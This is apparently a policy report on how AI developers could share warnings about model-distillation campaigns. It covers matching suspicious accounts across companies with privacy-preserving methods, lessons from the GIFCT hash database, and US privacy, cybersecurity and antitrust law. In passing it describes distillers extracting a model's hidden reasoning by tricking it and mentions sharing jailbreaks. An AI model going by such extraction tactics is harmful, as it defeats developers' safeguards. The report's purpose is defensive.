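Confidence levels are useful only if every member means the same thing by them. "Low" could mean that the sender has one kind of sign, and "medium" could mean that it has two and has checked for innocent explanations. The sender could raise a warning to "high" once another member finds matching activity in its own traffic and confirms it with a further sign. The warning would qualify as "high" if Amazon found the five accounts in the example and saw that they had also signed up within minutes of each other.

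The template separates confidence that distillation took place from suspicion about who is behind it. OpenAI could show that thousands of users were sending similar prompts without showing that they worked for Moonshot. Other developers can search for a card or a pattern without knowing the culprit, and a mistaken accusation against a named company could do a lot of harm. If members name a company, they should first agree on which name to use, since Anthropic writes about Zhipu while the agencies call the same company Z.AI.

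The action a sender requests matters because banning accounts alerts the distiller. Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and learned a good deal by watching it. If another company had closed the matching accounts, the operators might have changed their methods. A sender that is still investigating should be able to ask others to wait, although each company must stay free to protect itself.

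A centre will have to guess expiry dates at first. It might start with three days for a network address, a week for an email address, 30 days for a payment card, 60 days for a pattern of prompts and six months for a description of behaviour. If members keep finding matches near the end of a period, the centre can lengthen it. An expired indicator should disappear from members' filters automatically unless somebody has seen it again.

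When a warning turns out to be wrong before it expires, the sender should withdraw it under its original reference number, so that companies can find and reopen the accounts they closed because of it.

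## Matching signs across companies without exposing users

In the invented banking-software campaign, Anthropic's warning contained a card number and a pattern of wording, both scrambled. Amazon and OpenAI can search for them only if they scramble their own records in the same way. But a company that can do that may also be able to work out details about Anthropic's customers from the warning. Some methods make this much harder but take more work.

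### Plain lists and plain hashes

Without any scrambling, Anthropic would send OpenAI a list of suspicious email addresses, and OpenAI would search for them. This takes almost no work, and an analyst who doubts a match can look at the address itself. But if 50 of 1,000 addresses match, OpenAI has also received the addresses of 950 other people who use a competitor's product, some of whom have done nothing wrong. Plain lists are best kept for details that identify no customer, such as the address of a server that only the distiller uses.

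The companies could instead exchange hashes, the fixed-length fingerprints that banks use to identify malicious attachments. They first write their items in the same form, because "Ana@example.com" and "ana@example.com" have unrelated hashes. Each company then runs its items through the same public formula, which takes little computation, and they compare the results. The same address always gives the same hash, so a match shows that both companies hold it.

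Anyone can test a guess at a hashed email address by running the guess through the same formula, even though nobody can run the formula backwards. An OpenAI employee who wanted to read Anthropic's list could hash every email address in a large marketing database and check which results appear on the list. Boing Boing's *You can unscramble the hashes of humanity's 5 billion email addresses* (2018) puts the cost of hashing every email address in the world at $0.0069. Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan, in *Four cents to deanonymize*, found a marketing company that charged four cents to recover an address from its hash.

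Card numbers are no safer. The last digit is a checksum, so a guesser who knows the first six digits, which identify the bank, has only a billion possibilities to try. A receipt showing the last four digits would cut that to 100,000.

Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warn companies not to call hashed data anonymous. In a 2022 case, the agency alleged that the online counselling service BetterHelp sent Facebook hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used that information to target advertisements.

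This is a problem for the most detailed proposal for sharing signs of distillation. CNAS wants AI companies to copy the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose members exchange hashes of terrorist images and videos. AI companies would put hashes of suspicious signs in a shared database. Similar or matching hashes from different members are meant to reveal a campaign while preserving ordinary users' privacy. Plain hashes would not keep email addresses or card numbers private. They would work better for long prompts, which nobody could guess word for word, although a company that already suspected a particular wording could confirm it.

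### Adding a secret key

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation. The members agree on a key, hash their items with it and compare the results as before. A thief who steals the list but not the key can no longer test guesses. A keyed hash takes little more computation than a plain one, so most of the effort goes into distributing the key safely and replacing it regularly. A member that misses a key change will stop finding matches and may not notice.

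However, every member has the key, so a curious employee at OpenAI could still guess Anthropic's customers. The centre could hold the key instead. A member would mask an email address mathematically and send it to the centre, which would apply the key to the masked version. The member would then remove the mask to get a keyed hash, without learning the key or revealing the address to the centre.

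Members could still test guesses this way, but each guess would need a request to the centre. The centre could limit the number of requests and investigate a company that suddenly made a million of them. It would also have to guard the key, since anyone who stole both the key and the list could test guesses without going through the centre.

### Fingerprints for reworded prompts

None of these methods can match a prompt that a distiller has reworded, because changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. Thorley (2023), writing as GIFCT's director of technology in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, describes an alternative that gives similar items similar fingerprints. These fingerprints catch more altered copies than exact hashes do, but also produce more false matches and take more computing to create, store and compare.

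One way to fingerprint text is to hash every overlapping run of three words. Suppose Anthropic sees the prompt "Rewrite this old banking program in modern Java and explain every change", and OpenAI sees the same prompt with "step" in place of "change". Each prompt has ten runs. They share nine of the 11 distinct runs, so their similarity is 9/11, or 82 per cent. Hashes of the whole sentences would not match.

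A more thorough rewording defeats this method too. "Convert the following legacy finance code to Java, with a note on each edit" is a request for much the same work, but it shares no three-word sequence with the first prompt, so their similarity is zero.

Members must also choose how similar two prompts must be to count as a match. A threshold of 80 per cent would catch the first rewording, but 90 per cent would miss it. A lower threshold catches more distillers but also more customers who use the same template. Companies can reduce these false matches by removing the standard instructions of popular coding tools before comparing prompts.

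Short runs of words are much easier to guess than whole prompts. A company that received the fingerprints could hash "my cancer diagnosis" and learn whether a customer had typed it. Thorley also mentions signs that AI systems can reverse some hashing algorithms. Members should therefore add a key to the hash, and fingerprint only wording that recurs across many flagged accounts, so that one customer's medical history would never enter a warning.

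To catch full paraphrases, companies could compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. But an embedding good enough to recognise a paraphrase also reveals much of what the customer asked. It would be safer to use embeddings only inside each company and send other members a written description of the task, such as "converts old banking code to Java".

### Finding only the entries in common

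With private set intersection, two companies can find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One version relies on the fact that the order in which you raise a number to two powers makes no difference to the result. If Anthropic and OpenAI each have a list of suspicious cards, it works as follows:

1. Anthropic turns each card number into a large number by a public formula, raises it to a secret power, and sends the results to OpenAI.
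2. OpenAI raises those results to its own secret power and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own cards, raised to its power only.
3. Anthropic raises OpenAI's cards to its secret power. Both lists have now been through both powers, so a card on both lists gives the same result, and Anthropic can see which of its cards matched.

In a toy version, the companies keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose a card becomes the number 4, Anthropic's secret power is 3 and OpenAI's is 5. Anthropic sends 18, the remainder of 4³, and OpenAI raises it to the power 5 to get 3. OpenAI sends 12, the remainder of 4⁵, and Anthropic raises it to the power 3 and also gets 3. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret powers by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent based on curves.

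Anthropic learns which cards match and how long OpenAI's list is. OpenAI learns only the length of Anthropic's list, unless Anthropic tells it more. If OpenAI shuffles the results before returning them in step 2, Anthropic learns how many cards match but not which ones. The count would be enough for a first check on whether the two companies face the same campaign.

The calculations take little computing time. If one processor core can do 10,000 of them a second, each company would need about half an hour for two lists of 10 million entries, and a few seconds for lists of 12,000. Building the system and running it for every pair of members would cost more than the computing itself. Six companies make 15 pairs, but GIFCT's 39 members would make 741.

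Private set intersection also relies on members submitting honest lists. If Anthropic wanted to know which of its business customers also used GPT, it could add their cards to its list of suspects, and OpenAI could not tell. Members could limit the size of lists, log each comparison and let an auditor check that the entries came from flagged accounts. The basic method finds only exact matches, so it works for cards and email addresses but not for reworded prompts.

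An AI centre could use a different method for each kind of sign. Keyed hashes would suit a payment card that a company has already tied to a campaign, because the centre can send one warning to everybody. Private set intersection would be better for long lists of weak suspicions, most of which concern innocent people.

### The counter-terrorism database

GIFCT began in 2017 with four members and had 39 at the end of 2025. When one of them finds a terrorist video, it adds a hash to the shared database, with labels describing the content. A second member hashes what its users upload and looks for matches. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes a process in which a human reviews each match and decides what to do under the second member's own rules. Adding a hash never automatically removes anything from another member's platform.

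By the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items, or about six hashes per item. People who repost banned videos crop them, add borders or change the colours. After a gunman livestreamed an attack on a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022, members added 870 visually distinct items during the emergency response. The database had 46,280 hashes with the Buffalo label by the end of 2025. Distillers can vary a prompt even more easily than people can alter a video.

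Only about 200 of the database's 408,000 items are text, the same number as in 2022. Companies using it therefore have far more experience matching pictures than matching the kind of material AI companies would need to match. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, but GIFCT does not list it among the 23 companies and services that have connected or are connecting to the database.

Large platforms have always had the most control over GIFCT. Its board consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, advised by a committee of academics, officials and civil society groups, according to GIFCT (2025). GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that members elected Discord and Twitch to join the board for 2026. Meta managed the database until 2022, when GIFCT took over and withdrew access from five companies that had never formally joined. Governments have no access to the database.

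GIFCT's figures do not establish the error rate for its whole database. GIFCT (2022) reports second opinions on only 34,014 hashes, 1.6 per cent of the total, and reviewers judged 6 per cent of those to be outside the rules. GIFCT cautions that the 6 per cent cannot be applied to the rest, because members chose which hashes to comment on. It also gives the result as 0.097 per cent of all hashes, but that treats every unreviewed hash as correct. By the end of 2025, about 2 per cent of hashes had feedback.

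One of the mistakes was a music video with nothing violent, graphic or explicit in it. Its two hashes stayed in the database until another company questioned them. When members checked samples of their own hashes in 2022, they found few errors, but they could not verify some hashes because they had already deleted the original image or video. Under GIFCT's policy, hashes still generally stay in the database so that members can recognise the content if somebody uploads it again.

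Outsiders cannot check the database either. Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups made this complaint in the *Civil society letter to Nick Rasmussen GIFCT* (2020) and an earlier letter enclosed with it. They feared that companies were removing journalism and evidence of war crimes along with propaganda, and that small firms would delete every match because they could not afford reviewers. They asked for an independent audit of the material behind the hashes. GIFCT has since published more statistics and commissioned an outside review of its criteria, but the statistics do not show what a hash represents.

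The legal scholar evelyn douek raised a broader objection in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), calling for transparency and accountability when companies decide together what to remove. Douek's 2021 slides also list the lack of any remedy for mistakes among the database's faults. GIFCT requires each member to hear users' appeals, but if a user wins an appeal at YouTube, the same hash may still flag the content at Facebook.

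AI companies would be sharing suspicions about customers, which are harder to judge than videos because the second company usually cannot see the evidence.

Lantern, a child-safety programme run by the industry group Tech Coalition, is a closer comparison because its members share account information and behavioural signs. By the end of 2025 they had shared more than 2 million signals, which supported over 350,000 enforcement actions, according to the Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*. Those totals do not show how many of the actions were mistakes. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) warns that sharing usernames and other identifiers is more likely to cause misidentification than sharing hashes of content. Even so, one participant in the discussion it summarises thought that refusing to share at all was probably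 riskier, particularly for children.

### How much a second flag proves

Suppose an AI company has 10 million accounts, of which 2,000 belong to a distillation campaign. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It flags 1,800 of the campaign's accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only 15 per cent of its flags are correct.

Suppose a second company has an equally good detector. Suppose also that the two companies can link every ordinary user to an account at the second company, but only half of the distiller's accounts, because the distiller often used different cards. Of the 1,800 distiller's accounts that the first company flagged, 900 have a link, and the second detector flags 810 of those. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, it also flags 0.1 per cent of the 10,000 innocent users, or ten people.

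The companies now have 820 accounts with two flags, and 99 per cent of them belong to the campaign. At ten minutes per account, an analyst could review them in about 137 hours, compared with nearly 2,000 hours for all the accounts the first company flagged.

However, requiring two flags would miss 1,190 of the campaign's 2,000 accounts, whereas the first detector alone missed only 200. If distillers used enough separate cards and email addresses that the companies could link only a tenth of their accounts, just 162 would be flagged twice. A company should therefore use a second flag to decide which accounts to review first, and should not clear an account just because no other company has flagged it.

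A more serious problem is that the two detectors will often make the same mistakes. A university researcher who tests models will send the same long run of exam questions to Claude and GPT, and may look like a distiller to both companies. If 500 of the 10,000 innocent users are researchers like this, the number of innocent people with two flags rises from ten to about 510, and the share of correct flags drops from 99 to 61 per cent.

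Shared networks have a similar effect. Thousands of students may reach both companies through one university internet address. If a distiller has used that address too, and both detectors treat it as suspicious, they may flag many of the same students.

In every row of the table, the second company confirms 810 of the campaign's accounts, even as it repeats more of the first company's mistakes.

| Share of the first company's false alarms that the second repeats | Innocent accounts with two flags | Share of double flags that are right |
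|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (unrelated mistakes) | 10 | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 89% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 45% |
| 45% | 4,500 | 15% |

In the last row, the second company confirms 45 per cent of the correct flags and 45 per cent of the false ones, so the companies are no surer than they were with one detector. By relying only on confirmed flags, they also miss more than half the distillers' accounts that the first detector caught.

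Companies can make shared mistakes less likely by requiring two different kinds of evidence. For example, Anthropic might flag an account for its prompts, and OpenAI might flag the linked account because 60 other accounts used the same card. A researcher running an unusual test would probably not trigger both flags. Companies could also register genuine researchers, but would need to verify them because distillers already sign up through research programmes.

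No company knows in advance which row of the table applies to it. To find out, members could regularly pick a few hundred double-flagged accounts at random and investigate them thoroughly. GIFCT's feedback cannot be used for this because members do not choose the hashes at random.

### Protecting people who are wrongly flagged

No company should ban an account automatically because of one or two shared flags. Someone should first look for evidence in the company's own traffic. If the evidence is unclear, the company can slow the account down or ask the customer to verify its identity and explain its work. These measures would delay a distiller while letting an honest start-up keep its product running.

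Small developers may not have anyone to do this review, the problem GIFCT's critics foresaw. The centre could send them only its best-supported warnings, or employ reviewers they can call on. It should also prevent members from downloading its whole database at once, a safeguard the Global Network Initiative suggests.

The company that raised a flag should keep the evidence until the flag expires. If a privacy rule forces the company to delete the evidence sooner, the flag should expire then too. Otherwise an AI centre would build up accusations that nobody can check, as GIFCT did with some of its hashes.

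Any member that finds a mistake in a warning should be able to challenge it. In GIFCT, another member can disagree with a hash, but the company that added it decides whether to remove it. An AI centre could suspend a disputed warning until the sender has reviewed it, because a slow reply could otherwise leave a customer without access to several models.

Customers also need a way to appeal. A company that closes an account should say that it suspects distillation and offer a review by someone who did not make the original decision. It can do this without revealing which prompts or cards led to the flag. If the customer wins, the company should send the correction through the centre so that the customer does not have to appeal again to each of the other companies.

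The centre should publish the number of warnings it sent, the number that members withdrew and the number of appeals that succeeded. It could show more to an independent auditor, including samples of the evidence, because nobody can tell from a hash whether a flagged account belonged to a distiller. BSR, a non-profit that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, suggests this layered approach because publishing too much could help attackers manipulate the system.

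## Clearing the legal obstacles

Suppose Anthropic is ready to send its warning about the invented banking-software campaign. A lawyer at the company first has to decide whether it may disclose the scrambled card number and wording, whether any statute protects Anthropic if somebody sues, and whether rivals who exchange such warnings are colluding.

### Whether the company may disclose it

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what communications providers may reveal about their customers. It sets different rules for the contents of a communication and for records about the customer. Contents include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message. Records are other information about the customer, such as names, payment cards, network addresses and login times. In a 2014 case about Facebook and the games company Zynga, a federal appeals court held that contents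 are the message a user means to convey, while details that a computer generates in sending it are records.

A provider may not give contents to anyone unless an exception applies. It may give records to any private recipient but needs an exception to give them to a government agency. Anthropic could therefore send the card number to OpenAI but might have to wait for a subpoena before sending it to the FBI.

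CNAS describes the statute as restricting the disclosure of both contents and records, and calls its application to industry-wide sharing "unsettled". That seems too cautious for records shared only with other companies, since members of Lantern, the child-safety programme, already exchange account information. The doubts are more serious for prompts and for anything shared with the government.

Hashing a prompt may not be enough to make it a record rather than contents. CNAS lists hashed prompts among the "noncontent" signs that companies should be free to exchange. But someone who guesses the wording can use the hash to confirm it, which reveals the substance of the message. Using a secret key reduces that risk, but a careful lawyer would still treat the result as contents until a court or Congress settles the point. A written description such as "converts old banking code to Java" also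 comes from what customers asked, but a lawsuit seems unlikely over a description that fits thousands of accounts and identifies none.

One exception lets a provider disclose contents if this is necessary to protect "the rights or property of the provider", meaning the provider making the disclosure. Anthropic could rely on this exception to ask OpenAI whether it has seen the same prompts, because the answer would help Anthropic find out who is copying Claude. A warning meant only to help OpenAI protect GPT fits the exception less well. Amazon would have even more trouble relying on it, because a distiller who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud mainly harms Anthropic. The exception therefore suits requests, like those Singapore's banks send through COSMIC, better than general alerts.

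Consent is a simpler route. A provider may disclose contents if the customer who sent them agrees, so an AI company could state in its terms that it may share prompts from accounts it is investigating for distillation. Distillers who open fake accounts would also agree to this, because they accept the same terms as other customers. Courts would probably want the term to be clear and easy to find.

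It is also uncertain whether the statute covers AI services. Congress wrote it with email and rented computer time in mind. One part covers services that let people send and receive communications. A chatbot user writes to the company's own model, so the company is arguably the recipient, and a recipient may agree to disclose a message. Another part covers computer processing for the public, which seems closer to what Claude does. But it protects contents only if the provider has no authority to look at them for purposes other than storage and processing.

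The statute's protection may cover a bank's prompts to a business service that promises never to look at them, but may not cover a student's prompts to a consumer chatbot whose terms let the company train on conversations.

Few lawyers would want to test this, because a customer can sue over a wrongful disclosure for at least $1,000, though some courts first require proof of actual harm. A wrongful disclosure about 5,000 customers could cost $5 million before legal fees.

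If a private centre forwarded every record to the FBI, a customer could argue that Anthropic had used the centre to avoid the stricter rule for government recipients. A centre with close government ties might also count as part of the government. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private non-profit, was a governmental entity or agent because of its special legal duties and powers. The case was about unlawful searches, so it doesn't decide who counts as government under the Stored Communications Act. But it is a good reason to copy FS-ISAC's practice of giving a member's report to a government partner only if the member explicitly agrees.

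### Contracts and European law

A disclosure that the statute allows can still break a contract. Amazon would have to keep its privacy promise to cloud customers, and many large businesses negotiate their own confidentiality terms. The FTC can also treat a company's breach of its privacy policy as deception. Members of a centre could agree on a standard clause that permits narrow sharing about suspected distillation, but adding it to every existing business contract might take years.

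European data protection law applies to many customers in the EU even if the AI company is American. A payment card or a home network address is personal data when it can be linked to an individual. It usually remains personal data after being scrambled if the recipient can match it to a customer. A company does not always need consent, because it can rely on a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the customer's. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives fraud prevention and network security as examples. The company would still have to justify each kind of sharing, keep the data to a minimum, generally inform the people concerned, and have a lawful basis for sending the data to the United States.

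Given what happened to the Dutch banks' pooled monitoring, a new centre might begin by leaving European customers' identifiers out of its warnings and sharing only descriptions of methods.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Many of these problems would disappear if the warning fell under the 2015 Act. It allows companies to share a "cyber threat indicator" with each other or with the federal government "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which includes the Stored Communications Act. They must do so for a cybersecurity purpose. In return they get several protections:

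- **Liability.** Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing or receipt of an indicator.
- **Antitrust.** Exchanging indicators, or helping each other to investigate and stop a threat, does not violate antitrust law.
- **Public records.** Journalists and competitors cannot obtain the indicators through freedom-of-information requests.
- **Regulation.** Governments cannot use an indicator to regulate the lawful activities of the company that shared it, although indicators may inform new cybersecurity rules.

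The last two would ease the worry that warning the government might lead to an investigation of the sender. The Act also creates no duty to share information or to act on a warning.

These protections have limits that matter for AI companies. Congress left existing contracts and terms of service in force, so the Act would not release Amazon from its promise. The liability protection covers sharing a warning but not what a recipient does to a customer's account in response. For warnings to the government, it generally applies only if the company uses the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, so a private email to an FBI contact might not qualify.

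The antitrust exemption also excludes price-fixing, boycotts, and exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans. A file with the details of 3,000 flagged accounts could look a lot like a customer list, which is another reason to send one shared card number instead, or to use private set intersection.

Before sharing data, a company must check for and remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, and it can use software to do this. Anthropic could include details of the card that paid for 60 suspicious accounts, because the card connects them. If the card was stolen, Anthropic should remove the owner's name.

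### Whether distillation is a "cybersecurity threat"

Congress defined a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information on it. The definition leaves out any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" or a consumer licence. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify such a threat, including a method of defeating a security control.

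Some distillation fits the definition easily. Using stolen credentials, like those in Microsoft's 2024 lawsuit, is a familiar kind of attack. Extracting a model's hidden reasoning is also a strong case, because the reasoning is confidential and tricking the model into revealing it defeats a control. CNAS notes that many US developers hide their models' reasoning and that attackers can extract it this way. The campaign that OpenAI disrupted in July 2026, which bypassed the company's encryption, would probably qualify on similar grounds.

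Fake accounts are a harder case. Someone who lies about their identity to get around a regional block has arguably defeated a security control. But the model then gives them the same answers it gives any paying customer, so it is unclear what confidential information the company has lost. Its lawyers could argue that a model's abilities are confidential and leak through millions of answers. This is reasonable, but a judge might think it stretches the meaning of "confidential".

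Fraud at least helps with the exclusion for consumer terms, because that exclusion covers only actions that "solely" break terms of service, not those that also break criminal law. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law.

The legal case is weakest when a customer signs up under their real name, in a permitted country, with their own card, and uses the answers to train a competing model. On a consumer plan, this customer has only broken the terms of service, and Congress excluded such violations. The exclusion mentions only consumer terms, so as written it would not apply to a customer with a business contract. Even then, the company would have to show that copying the answers harmed the confidentiality or security of its system.

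In the banking-software example, the exclusion would therefore be a bigger problem for Anthropic, with its 3,000 personal accounts, than for Amazon, with its 40 business accounts. Yet Anthropic has the most reason to be suspicious and would send the first warning.

A company often has to send a warning before it knows which of these cases applies. The draft template could add a field for the security control that the accounts defeated, such as an identity check, a regional block or hidden reasoning. If the sender had to leave that field blank, its lawyer would know not to rely on the Act.

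Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance similarly said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that there was a good argument that the existing definitions already cover much of what AI companies need, but that the law would "absolutely" benefit from new ones that mention distillation attacks. Senator Schiff's office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) goes further and says that AI threat-sharing has no protection equivalent to that for cyber threats. That claim is too broad for stolen credentials and probably for hidden reasoning, but it is about right for ordinary accounts that break the rules.

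### A law that keeps expiring

Even a warning that clearly qualifies is protected only while the 2015 Act is in force. The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed during the government shutdown that followed. Congress has since extended it for short periods through provisions attached to spending bills. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports two lapses, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports "a handful".

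The latest extension of the Act expires on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced a bipartisan bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again. Congress had not passed the bill when Matishak reported on it that day.

Most of those involved want a long renewal, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for one. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a renewal until 2035, and Senator Gary Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the Act through the 2035 fiscal year. One of them would also have retroactively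 protected companies for what they shared during the 2025 lapse.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked all of this over a dispute that has little to do with sharing indicators. He wants the renewal to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials and had tried to influence content moderation under the Biden administration.

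It may end soon. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters's plain ten-year extension, to lead the committee.

The damage so far seems modest. Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in how much companies share, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting. An AI centre would be new to sharing, whereas the members of the Cyber Threat Alliance had years of practice, and lawyers used to the arrangement, before the law first lapsed.

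A centre can prepare for another lapse. The Act continues to protect anything that companies shared while it was in force, so members would not have to delete old warnings. Members could agree in advance that, during a lapse, they will keep exchanging the records that the Stored Communications Act allows them to share, but will not share prompts or send reports to the government.

Daniel suggested a medium-term renewal of the Act's current text, which would give Congress time to update it for AI. A short addition to the definition of a threat could cover large-scale extraction of a model's abilities through fraud or by getting around access controls. That change would bring distillation warnings under all the Act's protections, including its override of the Stored Communications Act.

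### Whether it is collusion

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those that fix prices. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its effects on competition against its benefits. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out that this analysis is slow, expensive and hard to predict. A company that loses to a private plaintiff pays three times the damages.

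In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that "properly designed" sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information, for example a malware signature, is technical and limited, and does not help companies coordinate prices.

In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. Melissa Holyoak, an FTC commissioner who dissented, warned that this would leave businesses "grasping in the dark". However, the agencies made clear that the withdrawal did not affect the 2014 statement (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026).

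AI developers may have lost less from the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines than its critics suggest. The guidelines had a safe harbour for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of a market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly could not have used it, because their combined share of any market for leading AI models would be above that limit.

In February 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. In mid-August, the law firm Wiley wrote that it was still unclear what guidance the agencies would adopt (*State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, 2026). For now, the 2014 statement is the main federal guidance relevant to distillation.

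### The case for a safe harbour

Supporters of a safe harbour worry mostly that companies will forgo cooperation. In March 2026, Lawfare published an argument that cautious companies may avoid cooperating simply because they think enforcers might act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remained unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other about distillation, according to a Bloomberg report that ICLE cites. ICLE also cites a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. The companies tested only models that were already public, possibly because of antitrust concerns.

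The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argues that the 2014 statement is too narrow for AI. It was written for threat signatures and network addresses. AI companies also want to exchange jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), poisoned training data and other weaknesses in their models. The group wants new guidance to cover both AI security and AI safety.

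ICLE wants the agencies to confirm that companies may share technical threat information whatever their market share, as long as they leave out prices, output and other commercial information. This would suit a distillation centre quite well. ICLE also proposes a safe harbour for pooling AI training data, but it would not work here because it requires members to aggregate or anonymise what they share. The agencies withdrew an older safe harbour for healthcare data in 2023. It accepted only data more than three months old, and by then a distiller's network address would have been useless for months.

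In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue for new legislation. Schnabel also endorsed the bill when its sponsors announced it, and gave feedback on drafts of the CNAS paper. These sources are therefore less independent of one another than they look.

### The case against one

The attorneys general of 11 states and Washington, D.C. told the federal agencies that they oppose exceptions for particular industries. They also oppose automatic protection for companies that exchange information through an intermediary or only in aggregated form. In their view, exchanging information can violate antitrust law by itself. The group includes California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

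They were writing about competitor collaboration in general, not distillation. But state attorneys general can also bring antitrust cases, and neither they nor private plaintiffs have to follow federal guidance. A federal statement would make a federal case unlikely, but it would not rule out one in California.

Distillation also raises a concern about competition that malware does not, because a distiller is training a model to compete with the established developers that would share warnings about it. If those developers defined distillation broadly, they could use the centre against a US start-up that had only broken their terms. Each developer may independently refuse to serve a competitor, but an agreement by all of them to do so would look like a boycott.

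Joint work on AI security has already drawn an antitrust warning. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to its Mythos model so they could look for security flaws. An article by Madhavi Singh, quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, warned that the coalition "risks violating" the Sherman Act. If early access for defensive work attracts that criticism, a joint effort to shut out competitors will attract more.

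A centre can deal with much of this through its own rules. Members should exchange evidence but decide separately what to do about each account. They should not share prices, release plans, exact business volumes or the names of customers they don't suspect. If the centre covered only access through fraud, stolen credentials or evasion of technical controls, a start-up with an honest account would have little to fear from it. An independent employee could check warnings before other members see them, and a record of each exchange would help if an enforcer asked questions later.

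The founders could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. It gave the Electric Power Research Institute a favourable letter in 2000 for a programme to exchange cybersecurity information, well before the 2014 statement. An article in ProMarket similarly suggested that AI companies seek guidance from the regulators before they collaborate. A letter would apply only to the plan the centre described and would not bind state enforcers. But the founders could request one without waiting for Congress, and they would have to write down exactly what members may share.

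### What the July bill would change

Senators Schiff and Banks and Representatives Latta and Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. It would give AI developers an antitrust defence if they collaborate in good faith and only to address a defined AI security risk. According to a summary on the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the Senate bill also requires written notice to the Justice Department, limits how companies may use what they learn, and lets courts stop conduct that harms competition.

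An affirmative defence is weaker than an exemption because a company that raises the defence has to prove that it met the conditions, possibly after years of litigation. In June, Latta had proposed stronger wording, published in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, under which qualifying exchanges would not violate antitrust law.

Besides the sharing of warnings, both texts would let companies coordinate some delays or restrictions to reduce security risks. This is much more delicate, since antitrust law is normally meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. There may be good safety reasons for such an agreement, but a centre for distillation warnings does not need that power, and a bill without it might meet less resistance.

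Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the bill, said that companies which can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent" (quoted by Senator Banks's office, 2026). This argument should appeal to sceptics of the industry, because if a centre's members still shared little after Congress had protected them, antitrust law could no longer be the reason.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. But an antitrust exemption would not change the Stored Communications Act. Even if Anthropic's lawyer no longer had to worry about collusion, the Act could still prevent them from approving a warning that contained customers' prompts.

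### Meeting officials in private

A centre that works with the government needs a place to talk frankly with officials. From 2006, companies could do this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), under the Department of Homeland Security. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that advise federal agencies to announce their meetings, hold them in public and publish their records. CIPAC was exempt, so a power company could describe a weakness in its network without making it public.

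The Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025 and has planned a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience (ANCHOR). The Secretary can exempt a new committee from the open-meeting rules without new legislation, so the obstacle is mainly administrative.

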